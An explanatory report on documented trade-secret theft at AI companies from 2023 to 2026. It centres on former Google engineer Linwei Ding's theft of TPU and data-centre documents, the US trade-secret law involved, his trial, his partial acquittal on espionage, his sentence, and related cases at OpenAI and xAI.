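# Documented trade-secret theft and intrusions at AI companies, 2023–2026

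## What counts as stealing an AI company's secrets, and which laws apply?

Trade-secret theft at AI companies means taking their confidential technical or business information, whether the thief is an employee or an outsider who breaks into their networks. A small number of such cases became public between 2023 and 2026. In the best documented one, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing files about the data centres where Google trains its AI models. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has sued a former engineer and also OpenAI, which recruited xAI employees. The court cases rest on a 1996 federal law, to which Congress added a civil claim in 2016, and the law has no provisions specific to AI.

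### The kinds of secret

A company can hold secrets in each layer of technology behind a large AI model. The lowest layer is the chips. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and also buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company. The next layer is the cluster management system, software that assigns computing jobs across the thousands of chips in a data centre. Above that are the source code for training and running models and the training methods, including which data to use, in what order and with what settings, and which attempts failed. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Companies also keep ordinary business secrets, such as product plans.

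Ding's case concerns the lower layers. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the material into seven categories. These include internal specifications for the four main components of the TPU, designs for the machines that house the chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The material also covered a custom network card that takes networking work off a server's main processor. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors did not charge Ding with taking any model's weights.

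Judges in these prosecutions must issue whatever orders are necessary to keep the secrets confidential, so the public record contains headings and short descriptions instead of the documents themselves.

### The two tests for a trade secret

Under the trade-secret chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any financial, scientific, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret, in any form, including designs, methods and code, if it meets two conditions. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

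Federal judges in California work from the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, which splits the second test into two requirements, that the information really is secret and that its value comes from the secrecy. Prosecutors have to prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but not that nobody ever disclosed it. Under the instruction, a novel compilation of public facts can also be a trade secret, even if every fact in it is generally known. That matters in AI because much of the underlying research is public, and a company's advantage may lie in how it puts the pieces together.

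Google's precautions, listed in the indictment, show what "reasonable measures" can mean at a large company. Google logged file transfers out of its network, required two-factor authentication and limited the most sensitive documents to employees whose work needed them. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement and took security training. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, but the jury disagreed on all seven categories.

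A company's "confidential" label does not by itself make information a trade secret. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files of confidential Google information in Ding's personal account and alleged that they included the seven categories of trade secrets, so the number of files is not the number of trade secrets.

### Three legal routes

The more general of the two federal crimes is theft of trade secrets, section 1832 of Title 18. The statute's text, which the UN's intellectual-property agency WIPO reproduces, requires prosecutors to prove several things:

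- The defendant knowingly stole, copied, downloaded, uploaded, sent or received the secret without authorisation. A recipient is guilty only if he knew that someone had stolen or improperly obtained it.
- The defendant meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
- The defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner.
- The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it.

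Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant used the secrets, so Fondo's argument that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files could at most weaken the proof of intent. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine on each count.

Economic espionage, section 1831, covers the same acts but requires a different state of mind. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality or a foreign agent. They need not show injury to the owner. An instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, so an ordinary private company abroad does not qualify. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count.

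Ding argued before trial that the espionage charge could not stand because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the text of the section contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. He also rejected the argument that Ding must actually have disclosed the secrets. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government, and after the trial Chhabria found too little evidence of that intent and acquitted him of espionage.

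Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed offence for both trade-secret theft and economic espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Courts must order restitution to the victim, and the government may confiscate property that the offender gained from the crime or used to commit it. Organisations face larger fines than individuals, up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater, for theft. The fixed figure rises to $10 million for espionage. The secret's value includes the research costs the organisation avoided, which for an AI chip could be far more than the fixed figure. Both laws also cover conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States.

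Sentences can fall far below these maximums. In September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

The third route is a civil suit, which the owner of a trade secret can bring in federal court for misappropriation under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Misappropriation covers acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means. It also covers disclosing or using a secret without consent, if the person obtained it improperly or knew it came through a breach of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, electronic espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or working the secret out independently.

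A civil case carries no prison sentence, but the judge can order the defendant to stop and can award the owner's losses plus any further gain the defendant made, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the judge may award up to three times that amount in total, plus lawyers' fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order officers to seize property before the defendant hears of the case. The owner must sue within three years of the day it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

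Congress also gives employees immunity from civil and criminal trade-secret liability under all three routes when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

### What an engineer may take to a rival

Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, the skills, talents and abilities that an employee develops at work are not trade secrets, and the employee is free to use them for a competitor. But a chip specification that passes the two tests remains a secret even if an engineer takes it only in memory. In practice, it can be hard to separate know-how from particular information. Knowing from experience that large training runs tend to fail in a certain way looks like skill, while knowing the exact settings that fixed one company's run looks more like a secret.

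In most American states, an employer can also hold a departing engineer to a promise not to compete for a reasonable period within a reasonable area, as the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. California, where Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids such promises in employment contracts, with few exceptions, however narrowly the employer drafts them, under section 16600 of its business code in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The clause is void even if the contract was signed in another state, and an employer that tries to enforce it commits a civil violation under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned its attempt at a nationwide ban, which would have removed the difference between the states, in September 2025, according to the California Dental Association's *Noncompete agreements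 are void and prohibited by law in California*.

Courts in many other states will also block a move to a competitor when the new job would inevitably lead the engineer to disclose the old employer's secrets. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), California's Court of Appeal has rejected that doctrine, though employers there can still ask for an injunction against threatened misappropriation. Similarly, a judge may not use the federal civil claim to stop someone from taking a job, and may set conditions on the job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

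When a Californian AI company loses an engineer to a rival, its main recourse is therefore a trade-secret suit, and it has to show more than the hire. A company called Hooked sued Apple over engineers who had moved there, and the court held that a departing employee's "mere possession" of trade secrets was not enough, according to the National Law Review. Apple itself sued Rivos, a chip start-up that had hired its engineers. Employment Law Worldview's *Apple v. Rivos Lessons for Companies Facing Claims of Trade Secret Theft* reports that the judge granted Rivos's motion to dismiss. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin also granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced xAI's engineers to bring secrets with them, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

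### From allegation to judgment

How much a reader can conclude from a case depends on how far it has gone. A civil complaint is one side's account. An indictment is somewhat stronger because a grand jury has found probable cause, but the grand jury hears only from the prosecution. Prosecutors widened the Ding case from the four theft counts in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to seven counts each of theft and espionage, and the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* included the standard reminder that an indictment is "merely an allegation".

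An admission removes much of the doubt only if the defendant admits the crime itself, not just bad behaviour. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company outside the AI industry, pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets over missile-detection technology and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told jurors they were not there to decide whether he was a bad employee, which "is not a crime".

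In January 2026 a jury unanimously found Ding guilty beyond reasonable doubt on all 14 counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. After a guilty verdict, the trial judge can still acquit if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. In June Judge Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed the question of whether Ding intended to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that in August Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place. Descriptions of Ding as a convicted economic spy written between January and August are now out of date. An appeal court may change the result again.

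In a civil suit, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A dismissal at that stage doesn't mean the judge found that nobody took anything. If the suit reaches trial, the plaintiff only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

The executive branch imposes sanctions without a trial. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, put the number of Chinese entities at five. No court has convicted any of the five.

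The main cases stood as follows at the dates given.

| Case | Material | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | TPU and GPU system designs, cluster software, network card | Guilty of theft (January 2026); acquitted of espionage (August 2026); sentenced to a year less a day (September 2026); appealing (October 2026) |
| Unidentified intruder, OpenAI | Employees' internal messages | Intrusion in 2023, known from press reports |
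| Xuechen Li, former xAI engineer | Confidential xAI information (alleged) | Civil suit and FBI investigation in progress (October 2025) |
| xAI v. OpenAI | xAI secrets that recruits allegedly took | Judge granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss (February 2026) |

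## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and how was he found out?

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding copied about 1,255 documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account. Google discovered this on about 29 December 2023, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Prosecutors gave the dates in the 2024 and 2025 indictments, and witnesses provided much of the detail at the trial in January 2026. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, but its verdict did not settle whether every other episode happened as prosecutors described it.

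### A second job in China

Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design firms before Google hired him in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), the fullest account of the trial. He wrote software that helped GPUs run AI jobs efficiently, and Google authorised him to see confidential material about its data centres.

By August 2020 Ding was talking to a recruiter in China, who later connected him with six companies. One turned him down for lack of experience in GPU research. Another thought someone used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt well elsewhere. In May 2022 he spoke by video with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that worked on ways to train AI models without pooling private data. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to his personal account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly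 600.

In June, after the first upload, Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock, according to the Department of Justice's 2025 indictment. He accepted and did not tell Google.

In August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library, and then asked whether it was confidential. According to the court's translation, quoted by The Wire China, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. That is close to California's rule on know-how, but Ding still worked at Google and had already uploaded hundreds of documents.

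Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, while still a Google employee. From December he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. After the release of ChatGPT, he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of AI chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. In their pitch document, they sought $5 million to $8 million for a cluster management system. In April they approached three large investment firms, but none invested. One of the firms, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation.

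Prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical details, Bloomberg Government reported. The uploads stopped on 2 May 2023, shortly after Ding resigned from Rongshu.

On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he had founded Zhisuan by then, though he did not incorporate it until October. Its planned product was again a cluster management system.

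Prosecutors described further deceptions in the application. They said that in August Ding sent MiraclePlus a demonstration video in which he explained technology that Google had built. He also listed a Google vice-president who had never met him as a referee, and the email address he gave for the vice-president was one that prosecutors said Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus wrote to that address to request a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him.

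On 20 November Ding signed seven per cent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. On 24 November, while still working for Google, he presented the company at the incubator's investor conference in Beijing. In his slides, he claimed credit for Google's computing platform of tens of thousands of "cards", meaning AI chips, and promised to "replicate and upgrade it".

### December 2023

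On 2 December, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he did not think Ding was in the office. Ding told him that he had kept the files as evidence of his work, had no other job and was not looking for one. Ding then signed an affidavit declaring that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public material from Google, and Fuller closed the case.

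The affidavit was false. The earlier uploads were still in Ding's first account when the FBI searched it in January. According to the Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, Ding also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download after the affidavit.

On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He returned to California late in the month, and on 26 December he emailed his manager to resign, giving 5 January as his last day.

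Two nights later, someone told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google's security team cut off Ding's network access within an hour, The Wire China reported. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. He then deleted thousands of PDF files and the voice changer from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. But the laptop's activity logs recorded the deletions, and the uploaded copies were still in his cloud account. Investigators found the 2022 and 2023 uploads when they searched his network activity history.

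Google collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents learned that he was due to fly out on 7 January and hurried to get a search warrant. At about six in the morning on 6 January, 18 officers and agents broke down his door with a battering ram, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). They took Ding's passport and questioned him in a car for about three hours without reading him his rights. Chhabria therefore barred prosecutors from using Ding's answers but let them use what agents found on his devices.

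A second warrant, on 13 January, covered the two cloud accounts. The grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March, and agents arrested him in Newark, California, the next day (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

### The seven categories of secrets

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Training speed depends on the connections between chips and the software as well as the chips themselves. The trade secrets in the Department of Justice's 2025 indictment cover most of that system.

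| Category | What the documents described | What it does in the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols and specifications for the TPU's main components | Performs calculations, reaches memory and communicates with other chips |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Holds the chips and links machines across many racks |
| 3 | TPU software | Manages each chip, carries messages between chips and assigns groups of them to jobs |
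| 4 | Design, performance and operation of GPU machines and systems | Holds the GPUs that Google buys and connects thousands of them |
| 5 | GPU software | Carries messages between GPUs and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 6 | A chip component on Google's network card, the SmartNIC | Moves large amounts of data across the network with little delay |
| 7 | SmartNIC software | Runs Google's high-performance and cloud networking on the card |

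The first category is the most detailed. Of the TPU's four main components, the TensorCore does most of the processing. The SparseCore, also called BarnaCore, speeds up calculations in which most of the numbers are zero and can be skipped. A third component connects the chip to its high-bandwidth memory, and the fourth, the inter-chip interconnect, lets TPUs communicate with each other. Someone designing a rival chip could learn from these documents how Google had built each part.

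The Department of Justice's 2024 indictment divided the material differently, with one count each for version 4 of the TPU, version 6, GPU systems and the cluster management system. The 2025 version has no separate category for the cluster management system, but categories 3 and 5 include the software that assigns groups of chips to jobs. Zhisuan proposed to sell this kind of product.

Priedeman told jurors that, according to the government's experts, the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, compared the documents to single pieces of a complex puzzle and argued that the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent building the machines.

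### How many documents?

Published figures for how much Ding took range from 105 to 14,000, mostly because they count different things. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The 2024 indictment's "more than 500" files and the 2025 indictment's "more than 1,000" are both minimum figures for the same material. Prosecutors did not explain in the second indictment why the number had doubled.

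Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents, about eight per cent of the total, contained trade secrets. The alleged secrets filled 2,425 pages, about 17 per cent of all the pages, which accounts for the "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict.

Some news reports confused pages with documents or files. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that Ding took over 2,000 documents containing trade secrets, but that figure is roughly the number of pages. Bloomberg Government, covering the opening of the trial, wrote 14,000 files where other accounts give 14,000 pages.

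| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | All confidential files, as alleged in 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | All confidential files, as alleged in 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything uploaded in 2022 and 2023, as presented in court |
| 105 documents | Those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages | Pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

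According to The Wire China, Ding uploaded 55 of the 105 documents in the summer of 2022, so he would have uploaded the other 50 in the months that followed. The 66 files that first drew Google's attention, in December 2023, are separate from these 105.

The jury convicted Ding on every category, though the defence had described what he copied as personal notes to help him remember his work. He had taken notes since his first day at Google, on subjects that included a self-help book, but the 105 documents covered far more than one engineer's own work.

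### How Google's safeguards performed

Google questioned Ding 566 days after his first upload, but only about the 66 new files. It discovered the main theft 21 days later, a detection lag of 587 days. The lag is 576 days if counted from 1 June 2022, the earliest date in the theft charges. The last of the main series of uploads was almost eight months old when Google found them. By contrast, Google noticed the upload of 2 December within six days.

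Google's transfer logs had recorded the evidence. The company also collected badge scans, internet addresses and login records in a database that software and analysts checked for suspicious patterns. But *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a Google security manager's testimony that Ding moved the material through an ordinary note-taking application, which removed the marks Google's software used to recognise company documents.

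Google's witnesses also pointed to the volume of data. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. At that rate, it would have logged about two billion during the 346 days between Ding's first and last uploads in the main series, so his 1,255 documents would have been easy to miss.

That explanation is weaker for 8 December. By then Google's investigators knew that Ding had just moved company files to a personal account, and they could have searched his history. Fuller instead relied on Ding's word and a signed affidavit. When investigators did search his history three weeks later, they found the earlier uploads at once. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, called the work of Google's insider-threat team "horrific", which seems a fair criticism of this part of the case.

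Ding had asked an intern to scan his badge while he was away, and she did so on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. Investigators discovered the scans on about 29 December, when they reviewed footage from the building's entrance. Some accounts instead credit an automatic location alert with catching him. The indictments mention an "Impossible Location Signal", which Google's system generates when an employee's badge opens a door in one place while the same person's account connects from another, but only as an example of Google's monitoring. The Wire China reported from the trial that the internet address of Ding's laptop should have exposed the mismatch, but Google did not flag it.

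The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. She also said that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office in 2023, which, if true, would make badge records poor evidence of where anyone was.

Other safeguards depended on employees telling the truth. Google required staff to report remote work from abroad and barred them from outside work that conflicted with its business. It also automatically restricted network access for employees travelling to China, but Ding still uploaded the 66 files from there.

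The defence disputed that Google had restricted the documents to employees who needed them, and said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers added that some documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential". The guilty verdict means only that Google's controls were reasonable, not necessarily good.

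Google learned of the main theft from a tip, not from any of these controls. Ding had advertised his connection with the company on a public stage, and someone told Google. The tip arrived ten days before Ding's flight to Beijing, and nobody has publicly identified its source.

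## Why were Ding's espionage convictions overturned while the theft convictions stood?

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dates from autumn 2023, after he had uploaded Google's secrets between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that when Ding took the secrets, he intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. For theft, they had to prove only that he meant to benefit someone other than Google, and they had plenty of evidence from 2022 and early 2023 that he meant to benefit himself.

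### From four counts to fourteen

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of theft and none of espionage. The second, in February 2025, had fourteen counts. Prosecutors charged each of the seven categories of secrets once as theft and once as espionage, so both charges rested on the same documents. The combined maximum sentence rose from 40 years to 175, though judges usually let such sentences run at the same time.

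Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts. At a hearing in April 2025, the judge indicated that he would probably refuse, though he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later refused, and Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* reports that he read the word "benefit" broadly. Unlike the theft section, the espionage section does not require the intended benefit to be economic, so a reputational, strategic or tactical benefit to a foreign government is enough.

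Chhabria was less persuaded by prosecutors' allegations about Ding's motives. Two of their theories were that Ding knew about China's national AI initiatives and that he meant to advance the country's AI goals. The judge found it "dubious" that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government rather than use an opportunity it offered to benefit himself. He also warned that an intent to help China as a country would not be enough. He allowed the counts to proceed on a third theory, based on an internal memo at Ding's company that described marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments. At that stage, prosecutors only had to allege an intent to serve government bodies. At trial, they would have to prove that Ding had that intent at the relevant time.

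### The trial

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Prosecutor Casey Boome told jurors that it was not a crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed. According to The Wire China, Boome said that Ding could not take Google's technology, found a company on it "and then offer to help a foreign government build the very same technology". Boome also said that Ding stole in order to help government-controlled organisations. But the quoted statement puts the offer after the theft, and the espionage convictions were later overturned because of that sequence.

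Prosecutors questioned an MIT computer science professor to show that Google's technology was secret and valuable, and a foreign-policy expert to show that AI was a priority for the Chinese government, Law360 reported. For Ding's own intent they relied mainly on his dealings in late 2023:

- In early November he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. He told the head of MiraclePlus, the incubator that was backing him, that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan in his start-up if MiraclePlus took part.
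- The next day he met officials from a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing.
- His company, Zhisuan, agreed with an institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply jointly for national and provincial research projects.
- At the Beijing investor conference he listed Lingang, the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and an industry-ministry think tank as prospective customers.
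- In about early December he applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai, and wrote that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

After the verdict, the Department of Justice said of this part of the case that Ding intended to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom machine-learning chips.

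The defence disputed the alleged trade secrets as well as Ding's intent. Ding's lawyers said that Google had already published some of the information in patents. Their technical expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone. In his closing argument, defence lawyer Grant Fondo said that Ding had apparently spent months intending to do things he never did, and that the government was asking jurors "to speculate", Bloomberg Government reported.

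Lora Krsulich, for the defence, had described the case as two powerful entities, Google and the government, joining forces against one man. Chhabria warned the defence that this created a "grave danger" that he would let prosecutors use the FBI interview he had earlier excluded. In the interview, Ding said that he had taken confidential notes "only for my career". That statement would have helped him on the espionage counts, but on the theft counts it would have come close to admitting that he meant to benefit himself.

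On 29 January the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after about three hours of deliberation. Jurors also had to mark which of the 105 documents they believed were trade secrets. That left less than two minutes per document, so they can't have spent long on what Ding was thinking on particular dates.

An FBI official then said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", and the think tank FDD repeated the claim in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). The claim went further than the verdict, because the jury had to find only that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, not that he acted on its behalf.

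### Why the theft convictions stood

In February Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial on every count, arguing in part that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Lawyers may exclude some jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race or ethnicity. Chhabria rejected Ding's claim in June, according to Law360.

On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions. In the order, as quoted by MLex, he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets. The evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself is stronger than the evidence about Zhisuan, because in 2022 he was negotiating with Rongshu, and his business partner did not choose the name Zhisuan until about March 2023. But the statute covers a benefit to anyone other than the owner, so a thief who takes secrets to get a better job or start a company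 easily meets that test.

### The timing argument

For espionage, the dates were decisive.

| Period | The 105 documents | Ding's business contacts |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2022 | Uploads 55 | Rongshu |
| August 2022–spring 2023 | Uploads the other 50 | Rongshu, then three investment firms |
| May–August 2023 | No uploads | MiraclePlus |
| October–November 2023 | No uploads | Lingang Group, Chongqing officials, a university institute |
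| December 2023 | Downloads the stolen secrets to his own computer | Applies to the Shanghai talent programme |

Chhabria explained his reasoning at hearings in May and June. His starting point was that Ding had completed the theft by spring 2023, when the last of the secrets reached his personal account.

Ding therefore had to have the Chinese government in mind by then. The evidence that he did dated from September 2023 or later, and Courthouse News reported that the judge thought it "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's contacts in November what he had intended the previous spring. In June the judge called the inference a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

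The December download could help the prosecutors' case because it came after Ding's meetings with state bodies. If it was itself a theft, the act and the intent would coincide. But Chhabria doubted that it was. He reasoned that each upload could be a separate theft because each took different information from Google, whereas the download only moved documents that Ding had already stolen.

He then pointed out that, whatever the statute meant, prosecutors had never argued to the jury that Ding committed theft in December. American courts do not uphold a conviction on a theory that the jury never considered, even if the evidence would have supported it. Fondo told the judge that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

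On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in that government. The evidence from September to December 2023 suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the passage MLex quoted. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reported that the judge called it a rare trial in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

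### Was it one continuing scheme?

The government's answer to the timing problem changed between the two hearings. In May, prosecutor Roland Chang said the uploads and the download were "two separate instances of the same crime". In June, Molly Priedeman described them as different means of committing one crime, with the "same trade secrets, same scheme, same goal". Boome argued a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022.

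Part of this is correct. The secrets were the same, the statute lists downloading among the ways to commit the offence, and Ding wanted to enrich himself throughout the period.

But the espionage counts required a continuous plan to benefit the Chinese government, and the chronology doesn't support one. When Ding began uploading, he was looking for a job, and Rongshu worked on data privacy. The supercomputer plan dates only from early 2023, and Ding and the chairman of Rongshu first took it to private investors. In The Wire China's account of the trial, the earliest dated meeting with a state body was with Lingang, more than 17 months after the first upload and about six months after the last.

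Ding's disorganisation also weakened the government's case. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) observes from the defence's perspective that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can each undermine proof of intent. If someone works methodically towards a goal, we can reasonably infer an earlier plan from their later conduct. But Ding moved from one employer, investor and business idea to the next, so his conduct in November 2023 is poor evidence of his intent in 2022.

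The government's argument is strongest for the uploads of February to April 2023, because Ding was by then planning a large AI computer in China, where state bodies were plausible customers. A judge reviewing a verdict must also draw reasonable inferences in the prosecution's favour, and Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could infer the earlier intent. But the fact that state bodies were plausible customers is not evidence that Ding had them in mind.

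Chhabria's remark about making money off the Chinese government is easier to challenge. A seller normally knows that the buyer will get something useful, and knowledge of a benefit is enough under the espionage section. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to provide services to government bodies could support the charge, even if the secrets were never disclosed. If prosecutors had presented the December download to the jury as a theft, and if the law allowed that, the evidence from the autumn might have been enough. The dates therefore support the acquittal better than Ding's commercial motive does.

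### The sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. A sentence of less than a year may matter because Ding is not an American citizen. Immigration law treats many theft offences with a prison term of at least a year as aggravated felonies, which usually lead to deportation.

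Restitution repays a victim's losses, so the $189,000 is not an estimate of what the secrets were worth. Miller reported a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported $25,000. One of them probably dropped or added a zero, and both amounts are well below the maximum. The court's written judgment would show the correct amount.

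### Sanctions on five Chinese entities

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three other entities. Two of the three are MiraclePlus's investment funds and the third is a company wholly owned by one of the funds, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had provided financial or other support. It listed the other three only for their ownership or control links to MiraclePlus.

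The sanctions block the funds' property under American jurisdiction and prohibit transactions with them, except for imports of goods, according to the Treasury listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). They also bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the funds' equity or debt. The State Department relied on Ding's seven theft convictions rather than the espionage charges, and said he had meant to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies.

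The timing of the theft also limits the sanctions. The department relied on U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which became law on 5 January 2023, and the department specified theft on or after that day. More than half of the 105 documents were already in Ding's account by the end of July 2022, so the sanctions must rest on what he took or downloaded from 5 January 2023 onward. MiraclePlus invested in November 2023, after the uploads had ended, so its money could have supported the use of the secrets but not the original taking.

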